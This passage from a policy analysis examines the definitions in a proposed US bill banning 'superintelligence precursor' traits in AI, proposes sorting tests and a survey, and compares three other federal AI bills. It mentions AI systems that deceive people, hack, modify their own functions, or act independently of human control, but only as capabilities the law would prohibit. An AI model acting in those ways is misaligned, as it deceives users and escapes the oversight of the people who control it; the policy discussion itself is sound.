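Counting models also reveals a conflict within the bill. Epoch AI counted at least 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and the pause would cover any successors of that size. The sponsors plan to let such work resume under charters. But models that large will usually be able to deceive people, and many will be able to hack, so the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, would still apply to them. That would leave the new department few advanced models it could lawfully charter. A reviewer should ask whether the drafters have an answer, such as an exemption for chartered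 companies.

Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he hoped the technology would produce medical breakthroughs. The 10^25 threshold does exempt most medical software from the pause, but the ban on precursor traits doesn't appear to depend on a system's size.

### Cases for the sorters

Nobody seems to have tested the six traits on real systems. The table gives five cases that would probably divide a group of sorters.

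| System | Trait it might have | What the sorters would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that runs machine-learning experiments | Automating AI research | Is it enough to automate part of the work? |
| Poker program that bluffs | Deceiving humans | Does deception within the rules of a game count? |
| Spam filter that retrains itself on new mail | Modifying its own functions | Is learning a change of function? |
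| Program that designs proteins for drugs | Uplifting the design of biological weapons | How much help is "uplift", and to whom? |
| Tool that breaks into a client's network to find weaknesses | Hacking into computers | Does it matter that the client agreed? |

The poker program is the clearest sign of over-inclusion. Hardly anyone would say that it could lead to superintelligence, but it deceives people by bluffing. One sorter could exclude it by insisting on the words "could lead to", and another could reply that the bill already settles the matter by listing deception.

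Such disputes matter more here than they would in SB 53. Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer who suspects that a model has a listed trait and continues anyway could be prosecuted. For a law like this, a reviewer might require the sorters to agree on 39 of the 40 systems instead of 36.

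### Testing the word "superintelligence" on readers

Some people use "superintelligence" as a warning and others use it as praise. Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence could act independently of human control. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Trump also wants to use the word for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. A voter who follows Trump's usage might think the bill would ban all AI.

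An experiment could randomly give half the participants the bill's actual title and the other half a neutral one, such as the "AI Prohibited Capabilities Act". Everyone would read the same summary of the six traits and then answer two questions: whether they support the bill, and whether it would ban any system that exists today. With 1,560 people in each group, this would cost about $3,100. If people who saw "superintelligence" in the title were much more likely to think the bill spared existing systems, the title would be misleading them despite the summary. If the answers were the same in both groups, the sponsors could keep the title with less concern that it misleads people.

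The definitions need redrafting regardless of the survey results. Drafters could replace "superintelligence precursor characteristic" with "prohibited capability" and define each capability by something a tester can observe. The clause on AI research, for example, could cover a system that "can choose, run and interpret experiments on AI models without human direction". The ban could stay just as strict, but members would have to decide whether each capability deserves prohibition. The current wording lets them avoid that decision by agreeing that superintelligence is frightening.

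### Three other federal bills

Three less drastic bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act defines its reach partly by the size of the developer. As introduced in July, it placed heavier or lighter duties on companies depending on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", but a small company could also build an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The loaded word "frontier" appears twice in the bill's name,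 as the acronym and as the first word of the full title, which begins "Frontier Risk Oversight".

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. A definition matters more in a licensing law like this than in a reporting law, because a developer just above the threshold can't release its model without permission. The reviewer should therefore focus on the count and on borderline cases.

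The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so its sponsors can change its terms without a formal amendment. That makes it the best candidate of the three for the full sequence.

"Advanced" and "frontier" suggest a rank, while the power to block "dangerous" models depends on a judgment about harm. These bills can keep the rank separate from that judgment if they use the label only to select which models the regulator examines. The Sanders-Casar ban has no such examination for precursors, because having the trait is already a violation.

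### Objections to the procedure

Review takes time, and some people think very little is left. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited a summer of AI incidents and asked for binding safety standards. They wrote that disclosure alone would keep falling short. If a catastrophe were weeks away, a badly worded ban could be better than none.

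Even so, the first three checks take about a day. Sanders and Casar announced their bill 20 days before they introduced it, which would have been enough time for several people working at once to finish all seven checks. Disputed definitions can also cause delay, as in Colorado, where enforcement stopped during xAI's lawsuit. In an emergency, a legislature could do only the checks on the text and let the definition expire after a year unless members renew it.

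Another objection is that neutral labels make laws harder to read. "Norb" does, and "Article 6 system" is nearly as unclear, but a reviewer needs "norb" only for the test. "Prohibited capability" is shorter than "superintelligence precursor characteristic" and makes the clause's effect clearer. The title is a harder case, because voters can quickly see from the word "superintelligence" what worries the sponsors. A legislature might reasonably keep the word there, as long as the summary makes clear that the ban also covers some current systems.

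Reviewers' own values can also bias the review. A reviewer who favours the ban may choose frightening systems for the sorting exercise, while an opponent may choose mostly poker programs and spam filters. Reviewers can limit this bias by letting each side pick half of the cases, fixing the cut-offs before anyone sees the results, and publishing every sorter's answers. In surveys, the choice of neutral label can be biased, so both sides should approve it.

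These precautions can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers might agree that the ban covers a certain coding agent and that the agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but still disagree about whether to prohibit it. Members of Congress have to make that decision when they vote on the bill, and voters can hold them responsible for it.
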